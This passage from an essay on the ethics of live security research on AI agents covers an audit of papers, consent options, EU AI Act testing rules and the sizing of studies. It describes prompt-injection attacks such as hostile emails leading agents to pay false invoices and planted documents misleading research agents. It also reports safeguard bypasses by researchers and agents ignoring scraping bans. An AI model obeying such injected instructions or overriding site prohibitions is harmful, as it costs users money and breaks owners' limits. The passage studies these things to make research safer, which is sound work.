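| Ethics statement | 20 had a separate section, 17 had scattered remarks, 17 had nothing |
| People affected, and benefits to them | 30 named at least two groups, 24 named one |
| Harms as well as benefits | 24 mentioned both; 4 of these weighed them and explained the decision |
| Possible misuse | 31 recognised it, 19 of them with a concrete example |
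| Effect of better models in future | 9 mentioned it; 2 of these expected more misuse |
| Protection of the experiment | 49 described a measure, 18 of them more than one |
| Ethics review | 9 might have needed one and reported none; 1 other reported a screening that found no board review necessary |
| Disclosure of new flaws | 1 found new flaws and reported them |
| Bypassing a model's safeguards | 9 did so and none reported telling the provider; 3 others chose a model with weaker safeguards |
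| Release of the agent | 21 published the code, 6 only the prompts; 4 withheld or restricted it for safety; 23 did not mention release |
| Advice for defenders | 17 gave some, 4 of them specifically about AI attackers |

Of the 31 papers (57%) that recognised possible misuse, 24 reported no concrete measure against it. Across all the papers, only eight (15%) reported one. The measures counted were disclosing a flaw or a bypass, restricting access to the agent for safety, and giving advice specific to AI attackers. This definition is strict, and including general security advice raises the count to 17. Some of the 23 teams that didn't mention release may also have kept their code private for safety.

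By contrast, 49 papers (91%) described protecting the experiment, such as by running the agent in a sandbox or having a person approve its commands. Happe and Cito conclude that safeguards commonly protect the experiment and not the public. This slightly overstates the point, since a sandbox also protects the public during the test, but it doesn't protect them once somebody else downloads the agent. Most of these papers described only one measure, and the incident at the UK AI Security Institute showed that virtual machines help little if the agent can also reach the internet.

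Nine papers might have needed an ethics review but reported none. Four of them had attacked purpose-built test systems over the public internet. Happe and Cito counted these four because an accident could affect someone else. The evaluators' accidents in 2026 support that caution.

In nine papers, researchers bypassed a model's safeguards, which seems to reflect a habit in the field. Happe and Cito trace the habit to the two early works they started from, one of which was their own. Researchers in three papers contacted providers about dangerous abilities they had observed, but no paper reported disclosing a bypass. A researcher who finds a reliable method has no good reason to assume the provider already knows that its safeguards are easy to get around, though it may.

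One main limit of the audit is that no second person independently coded all the papers. Happe coded them and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models also coded them, and Happe and Cito reviewed the disagreements. The other main limit is that the audit covers only what papers report, and a team may have consulted its review board or written to a provider without mentioning it. Since most of the papers predate the 2026 rules, the results provide a baseline for later comparison and do not show that researchers were breaking those rules.

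### What "no human subjects" settles

Three agent papers from 2026 differ in how they address who might be affected. *SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested security instructions that make coding agents less likely to obey malicious requests. Its ethics statement closely follows the USENIX outline. The researchers ran the agents in containers without external network access, never compiled the malware that the agents wrote, and withheld it from publication. They explain that the study did not need review by an ethics board because it used no human participants, private user data or unauthorised access to other people's systems.

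That conclusion is reasonable for their experiment, but mainly because of the containers. A researcher who planted instructions on a public web page, as in the flight-booking example, could also truthfully write that the study had no human participants. So a reader learns more about the danger to strangers from the sentence about network access than from the one about human subjects.

Parts of the statement read as if the authors were filling in a form. Under the principle of justice, they write that testing models from six providers kept the burden from falling on one, but that principle was meant to protect people, not to spread testing among companies. They also name users as beneficiaries but don't mention that users might trust a protected agent too much, even though 43.6% of attempts to make the agents do something harmful still succeeded with the general version of the instructions.

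In *FORGE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how false documents can mislead agents that research a topic and write a report. They mention neither human subjects nor ethics review, but they explain in their ethics statement that they ran their own copies of three agents, changed no live web pages and attacked no commercial product. They also withheld the false documents and the tools for making them. Readers learn much more about the risk to strangers from these details than they would from a sentence about human subjects.

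The statement still has gaps. Pan and colleagues call the tests strictly offline, but elsewhere in the paper they describe fetching real documents through a web search service and adding the false ones to them. The searches were harmless, but "offline" should mean that nothing left the laboratory. The statement also doesn't mention telling the developers of the three agents about the weakness, which USENIX would expect researchers to do before submission.

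The third paper did involve people. In *SCRAPEBENCH*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) tested whether agents respect websites that forbid scraping, the automated collection of their content. They told agents to scrape 1,626 popular sites that prohibit it and compared the results with those from 180 human participants. Given a plain request, most agents complied with the prohibition less than 5% of the time.

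The website owners had refused access to certain pages, but a review board would naturally concentrate on the 180 participants, because they are the human subjects. The study combined six models with eight versions of the request, so each site was the target of 48 trials, with up to five page requests in each. The agents apparently contacted the live sites. Even 240 requests would hardly affect a popular site, so the harm was probably negligible. Still, because Imperial and colleagues were measuring whether an agent tried to fetch a forbidden page, they could have recorded the attempt and returned a stored copy without sending any requests to these sites.

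### Whether the rules change what researchers do

Nobody has yet compared researchers' conduct before and after conferences introduced ethics rules. The best evidence comes from *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with ten senior and ten junior security researchers and an analysis of 99 calls for papers. When USENIX Security first required ethics sections, for its 2025 conference, it rejected more than 20% of submissions in the first round, mainly because the section was missing.

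More than half of the interviewees said that writing an ethics section helped them reflect on their research. One had thought more about ethics for USENIX than for any other conference and now uses that analysis as a starting point for later papers. However, two junior researchers admitted copying wording from other papers or having a language model write the section. Researchers who agree to be interviewed about ethics are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, so copying may be more common than it was among the interviewees.

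The argument for requiring an ethics section in every paper is that researchers who write the most troubling papers often don't realise that ethics applies to them, so they would skip a voluntary one. A compulsory section makes them consider the question, though usually after they have finished the experiment. Authors who know the rules in advance could plan differently, and *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) helps them work out whom a study might affect. But two senior interviewees recalled a service that answered authors' ethical questions early and closed because hardly anyone used it.

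Conferences also enforce their standards inconsistently. One interviewee had seen a leading conference reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it. Several conferences have ethics committees, but these normally see only the papers that reviewers flag, and reviewers who focus on the technical work may miss ethical problems.

Happe and Cito predict that authors will be able to satisfy most of the rules by describing harms without preventing them. The rules do make this easy, because a committee can check in a minute whether a paper lists the people affected, but has to understand the experiment to judge whether the authors could have protected them better. USENIX's requirement to justify the method of a live experiment is harder to meet with boilerplate, if reviewers ask what a safer method would have found.

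### Work that no conference reviews

These rules apply only to people who want to publish at a conference. Silverfort described its experiment on its own website and O'Reilly gave interviews to the press, so neither needed a program committee's approval. Academics can also post a rejected paper online, although two of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees thought this hardly mattered because such papers do little for a career. A security company wants to reach customers and journalists, so it loses very little if a conference rejects its work.

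The gap is especially large for live attacks on agents, because companies and independent researchers have carried out the best-known ones. They could still write the page that USENIX asks for. On that page, Silverfort would have had to list the people whose usernames it collected, describe what it did to protect them and explain why it needed six days. Journalists covering such experiments could ask for the same information before repeating the number of victims.

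## Standards for consent and for limiting harm

Conferences ask authors to justify a live experiment, but authors still have to decide whom to ask for permission, how many people to expose and when to stop. Researchers whose work no conference reviews have to make the same decisions. European law, public surveys and elementary statistics can help with these decisions.

### Five ways to get permission

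Researchers can ask each user for consent, or recruit a panel of users who agree to take part in tests at times they won't know beforehand. They can ask whoever runs the platform for consent, which is called gatekeeper permission. They can survey similar people and infer what users would accept. Or they can say nothing until the study is over and then debrief everyone.

| Form | What it secures | Where it fails |
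|---|---|---|
| Direct consent | Users know what will happen, can refuse, and can restrict what the agent may reach | People who expect a test may behave differently |
| Opt-in panel | Users agree in advance but can still be surprised | Volunteers may differ from other users, and a vague agreement covers very little |
| Gatekeeper permission | Someone on the platform's side can stop the test and contact users | The gatekeeper does not bear the users' risk and cannot agree for them |
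| Survey of similar people | Researchers find out which designs most people would reject | People who would have refused take part anyway |
| Debriefing | People can check their accounts, complain and have their data deleted | Nobody can refuse beforehand |

Panels suit agent research. Members know that attacks will happen but not when they will come or what they will look like, which is enough secrecy for most studies. Employers do something similar when they warn staff to expect fake phishing emails. A member could exclude a work account or set a spending limit before the study starts, and the researchers would have contact details for everyone they needed to warn.

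The EU's AI Act, as consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines informed consent as willingness to join a particular test after learning everything relevant to that decision. An agreement to "take part in security research" would be too vague to meet this definition. A panel agreement could come close by stating the kinds of attack, the maximum number each member will face, the data the researchers will keep and the date the study ends.

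Members also need to be able to leave the study. In *Prototype Ethics*, Mollen asks whether what people lose by withdrawing amounts to a penalty when their home doubles as a laboratory. A panel that rewarded its members with a free agent would create a similar problem if leaving meant losing an assistant with months of stored memories, so members who leave should be able to keep the agent.

A gatekeeper, unlike individual users, can keep track of how many studies are under way. *Do Know Harm* warns that many research projects can together damage a community even if each is harmless by itself. If ten teams each persuade 20 people to install a test skill, 200 marketplace users are affected, and no single team knows the total. The article also advises researchers to drop most designs that a community strongly opposes. When leaders refuse permission, researchers often study a different community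 instead.

### What the public accepts in online experiments

*Public Attitudes Towards Social Media Field Experiments* (Straub, Burton and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 499 Americans who regularly used Facebook, X or Reddit. The respondents read short descriptions of four published experiments, which had used methods such as private messages, public replies and automated accounts, and rated each from −2 (completely unacceptable) to 2 (completely acceptable). On the whole, they found the experiments somewhat acceptable, and liberals rated them 0.37 points higher than conservatives did.

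Straub and colleagues also asked which of nine factors affected people's concern about such research. Participants' awareness of the study ranked highest, with 38.3% of respondents calling it extremely important, compared with 21.2% for the type of data and 16.1% for the number of users studied. People can apparently tolerate an experiment and still want to know about it, which supports prompt debriefing. But Straub and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 30% of papers mention debriefing.

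The survey also weakens the argument that people accept research by using a platform. Only 51.8% of respondents thought academics had sent users private messages as part of experiments, and the others could hardly have agreed to a practice they didn't know about.

These results may not carry over to agents, because an agent with access to a bank account can lose its user's savings, while an unwanted message on social media wastes a minute. The researchers who ran the experiments had also approved the descriptions for accuracy, and may have been slow to notice wording that made their work sound harmless. Researchers planning an agent study could describe it, including what might go wrong, to people who use the same agent and ask whether they would take part.

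Even if a survey found that nearly all users would accept a test, the study would probably include some people who would have refused. If 90% of users would accept the test and researchers run it on 97 users, about ten of those would have refused. If 99% would accept it, the chance that all 97 would is only about 38%. Researchers can therefore use a survey to rule out a bad design, but it is a much weaker substitute for consent, even when the design is good.

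### Whether an agent can consent for its user

Suppose a website tells visiting agents that it is running an experiment and asks them to click "Agree" before continuing, and an agent looking for a hotel clicks. In most US states, the law on electronic transactions allows software to form a contract for a person who never reviewed the terms, so the agent could probably book a room this way. Consent to research is different because it depends on a person understanding what will happen and choosing it, and this user doesn't know the agent was asked. The AI Act's definition of informed consent also requires the subject's own willingness, and the only substitute mentioned in its consent rules is a legal representative.

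An agent's click on a consent form is especially poor evidence of its user's consent in this field. The experiment may be testing whether agents follow instructions on web pages, and the request to click is one of those instructions. Agents that follow such instructions most readily would also be the most likely to agree, so the study would be most likely to enroll the people whose agents are easiest to exploit.

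An agent could pass a researcher's request for consent to its user and wait for an answer. The researcher would need evidence that the user had answered, because the agent might agree just to continue its task. A confirmation on the user's phone would be enough if the agent could not control the phone. Users could also leave instructions in advance, such as "accept university studies that read only public pages and take less than a minute". Those instructions would count as the user's own consent, but only to what they describe.

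If an agent declines to take part in a study, researchers should leave it alone without asking whether its user would have agreed. A mistaken refusal loses the study one observation, while a mistaken acceptance could do a stranger much more harm. This is a proposal, not settled law or practice.

### What people in the user's inbox are owed

A volunteer cannot consent for the hundreds of people whose messages may be in the volunteer's inbox. Asking all of them would not be feasible, and it would reveal that the volunteer was in a study. The researchers' obligations to these people depend on how the study might affect them.

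Researchers owe confidentiality to people whose only involvement is that their old messages are in a volunteer's inbox. They can avoid reading those messages by having software on the volunteer's machine report only the result. A doctor or lawyer should not volunteer a work account, because the confidential information in it belongs to patients or clients.

The researchers owe more to people the agent might write to, since a false message could frighten them or cost them money. The researchers should hold every outgoing message during the test. If the experiment depends on replies, they can recruit a few correspondents beforehand. If a message gets out anyway, they should tell its recipient as quickly as they tell the volunteer.

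Researchers can often keep correspondents out of the experiment altogether. To test whether an agent will forward an invoice to a stranger, they can invent a single invoice, put it in a separate folder and give the agent access to nothing else. This loses some realism, because years of real mail might distract the agent or make the request look suspicious. The researchers can check how much that matters by also testing the agent on an inbox of their own filled with invented mail.

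### The EU's rules for real-world tests

The AI Act contains unusually detailed rules on consent to real-world tests of AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The amendment's testing provisions apply from 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

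The main article on testing already covered high-risk systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and policing. It now also covers AI in some products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. A new article allows member states to set up similar testing schemes for another group of products, including cars and aircraft. The article on informed consent did not change.

A company that tests a high-risk system on the public, outside a scheme supervised by a regulator, has to meet these conditions among others:

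1. It writes a testing plan and gets the national authority's approval. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, that counts as approval unless national law says otherwise.
2. The test lasts no longer than it needs to, and at most six months. The company can extend it by another six if it explains why.
3. Every subject consents beforehand, after learning the purpose of the test, its duration, any likely inconvenience and whom to contact. The subject receives a copy of the dated consent.
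4. Subjects can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering for it, and can have their personal data deleted.
5. Qualified people oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard what the system decides.
6. The company reports serious incidents. It must fix the problem immediately, or else suspend or end the test. It is liable for damage under the ordinary liability laws.

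The police are exempt from the consent rule if asking people would make a test impossible. The test must not affect those people negatively, and their data must be deleted afterwards.

The requirement that decisions be reversible would be especially hard for an agent to meet, because some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. The new article on products such as cars omits this requirement, presumably because collisions cannot be undone. The requirement would still be a good rule for agent studies. Researchers could limit a test to actions they can undo, such as moving a file, and intercept the rest.

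These rules bind only companies that provide high-risk systems or plan to, and they cover tests of a system for its intended purpose before it goes on the market. They don't cover a security firm that attacks somebody else's agent, or a provider that studies an assistant it has already released. The Act also exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, which may exclude many university experiments. A "subject" is a person who participates in the test, so people whose messages are in a user's inbox probably don't count. The rules would have bound few, if any, of the researchers in the disputes described earlier, though data protection and computer crime laws may still apply to them.

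Mollen (2024), in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, argues against such gaps because he finds no meaningful difference between regulated and unregulated research that would justify protecting one group of people less than another. He would therefore hold everyone who does research to the same ethical standards. The AI Act's consent article would be a reasonable starting point, since companies and independent researchers can follow it voluntarily.

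### Weighing outcomes against rights

Researchers can agree on all the facts about a live study and still disagree about whether to run it. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) traces such disagreements to two traditions in moral philosophy. Consequentialists judge an action by its results, so they may accept harm to a few people if enough others benefit. Deontologists start from duties and rights and hold that some ways of treating a person are wrong however much good they do.

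In one scenario that Kohno and colleagues devised, hackers steal and publish the records of a company whose software matches applicants with jobs. Many people suspect the software of bias. The applicants ask for all copies of their data to be deleted, but a research group still has a copy and could use it to test the software. A consequentialist would go ahead, because the theft has already happened and a fairer system would help far more people than the study would upset. A follower of Kant would refuse, because the study would use the applicants merely as a means to help others. Even asking them for consent would be wrong on this view, since the researchers would have to look up their contact details in the stolen data.

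A team that has taken usernames from strangers' computers is in a similar position if it wants to warn those people. The objection is weaker in this case because a warning benefits them, whereas a request for consent benefits the team.

Most of the security researchers whom Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed described ethics as balancing harm against benefit. The researcher estimates both, and has a paper or a product that depends on the result, even if balancing is a natural way to think about a live attack that puts a few people at small risk and may teach thousands to avoid a real one. Kohno and colleagues advise researchers to state such interests openly and to consider ethics before they decide. They say the answer to whether a study should go ahead is sometimes "no", and they warn against choosing a framework because it permits a study the researchers already want to do.

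Luck complicates the consequentialist view. In another scenario from Kohno and colleagues, an internet scan crashes insulin pumps in hospitals. In a variation, the researchers know that the scan could crash machines and run it anyway to improve their chances of publication, but nothing crashes. Judging the scan only by what happened gives little reason to object, but judging it by what was likely to happen still requires asking how big a risk the researchers took. The same question applies to anyone who defends a live attack on agents by reporting that it did no damage.

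The two traditions agree about most of the disputed agent studies. Both would condemn Silverfort's test, because it overrode people's right to refuse and most of its 3,900 runs added risk without adding much knowledge. The traditions conflict when no safer study could answer an important question. The Common Rule offers a sensible compromise, because it allows consent to be waived only when the risk is minimal, however large the expected benefit. This would prohibit some valuable studies, but it protects people from researchers who overestimate the value of their own work.

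### How many people a live study needs

Researchers often need fewer people than they expose. To prove that an attack is possible, they need one success, which they can usually get on their own machine. Estimating how often it works takes more cases. The standard formula for the number of independent cases at 95% confidence is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ m²

where p is the true success rate and m is the margin of error. Researchers don't know p in advance, so they assume 0.5, which gives the largest n. For a margin of 10 percentage points, n is 0.9604 ÷ 0.01, or about 97. For 5 points it is about 385, because halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

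Each additional exposure also adds risk. If one exposure in 1,000 has an unforeseen side effect, such as a cancelled order or a panicked call to a security team, the chance of at least one side effect in n exposures is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| What the researchers do | Exposures | Chance of at least one side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the attack works once | 1 | 0.1% |
| Match the number of developers in O'Reilly's test | 16 | 1.6% |
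| Estimate a rate to within 10 points | 97 | 9% |
| Estimate a rate to within 5 points | 385 | 32% |
| Match the number of runs in Silverfort's test | 3,900 | 98% |

The side-effect rate of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, and a small pilot cannot confirm it. If 16 exposures caused no side effects, the true rate could still be as high as 17% at 95% confidence. Researchers would need about 3,000 exposures without a side effect to show that the rate was below 1 in 1,000. They should do as much of that testing as possible on their own machines, even though strangers' computers will differ in ways they can't fully predict.

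The calculation also assumes that exposures are independent, but repeated runs on one person's computer are not. Suppose 390 people each ran a skill ten times, and each person's agent did the same thing every time. The researchers would have 3,900 runs but only 390 independent cases. The chance of at least one side effect would be about 32% instead of 98%, and the researchers would know no more about the success rate than if each person had run the skill once. Researchers should therefore report the numbers of people and runs separately, and stop the test on each computer after the first run.

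The 10-point margin accounts only for chance, so a larger panel would not correct for members who are more careful than other users.

### Planning a live study

Suppose a university team wants to know how often people lose money because their AI agent pays a false invoice after reading a hostile email. Laboratory tests can show how often an agent attempts the payment, but not how often its user notices and stops the payment. The team could plan the study in the following order. Existing rules support most of these steps, but the specific numbers and thresholds are suggestions.

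1. *Necessity.* The team writes down its question and explains why private tests, public records and donated logs cannot answer it. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* recommends listing the people a study might affect as soon as its goals are clear, and again during detailed design. Kohno and colleagues suggest going through each person's possible losses, benefits and rights under every option, both with and without a real attacker.
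2. *Least intrusive design.* USENIX already expects authors to look for other methods, even harder ones. The team chooses an opt-in panel, because members who have agreed to receive false invoices can still be caught off guard by one.
3. *A cap on exposures.* A margin of 10 points is enough to distinguish a rare problem from a common one, so the team needs 97 people and sends each of them one invoice. It starts with ten and waits a day before continuing. No existing rule sets such a number.
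4. *Least data.* EU data protection law limits personal data to what the purpose requires. The team records whether the agent tried to pay, whether the user stopped it, and which version of the agent it was. It keeps no message text.
5. *Containment.* Medical challenge trials protect bystanders in the design itself. The supplier here is fictional, the payment goes to a test account that moves no money, and a filter holds any other message the agent tries to send during the test.
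6. *Live monitoring.* The AI Act requires qualified people to oversee a real-world test. A team member watches every attempt as it happens, so invoices go out only when someone is on duty.
7. *A stopping rule.* The Act tells companies to fix, suspend or end a test after a serious incident. The team sets a lower threshold, and stops if any message gets past the filter or any participant loses money. It also stops at 97, however interesting the results are.
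8. *Notice.* Participants learn what happened the same day, including how to check their accounts and have their data deleted. If anyone outside the panel receives something, the team tells that person too.
9. *Independent review.* Someone with no stake in the results approves the whole plan before the first invoice goes out, and can refuse. A university has a review board for this. For others, *Do Know Harm* suggests seeking or creating an independent body of ethical advisers, modelled on the committee that advises conferences in human-computer interaction.

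If 30 of the 97 agents attempted the payment and their users didn't stop them, the team would report a rate of 31%, with a range of about 22% to 40%. This estimate is precise enough for a provider to see that its confirmation message isn't working. A provider that wanted to know whether a new message had lowered the rate from 31% to 25% would need a much larger study, and would have to decide whether the answer was worth the additional risk.

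### The objection that attackers face no such limits

Security researchers may rightly object that a study that requires consent and stops after 97 victims will underestimate a real attack, which has neither limit. They can correct for much of this without exposing anyone by running the unrestricted attack on their own agents and using the panel only to study people's reactions. If 60% of agents in the laboratory attempt a payment and 30% of panel members fail to stop one, about 18% of attacks that reach an agent would succeed, provided that the users whose agents attempt the payment aren't unusually careful or careless. This estimate is rougher than one from an unrestricted live attack, but it is good enough for most decisions about warnings and repairs.

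As with the attacks on ClawHub, the presence of criminals also doesn't give researchers permission from the people at risk.

Delay is a more serious concern. If thieves rob ten people a day and a committee takes three weeks to approve a study, 210 people lose money in the meantime. In most cases, though, the study would not have stopped those thefts. A researcher who knows about a flaw can report it immediately, without an experiment or a committee. When a study is urgent, a committee can approve a general plan in advance, including its cap, containment and stopping rule, so that researchers later need only show that a new test fits the plan. Medical researchers prepare for epidemics this way.
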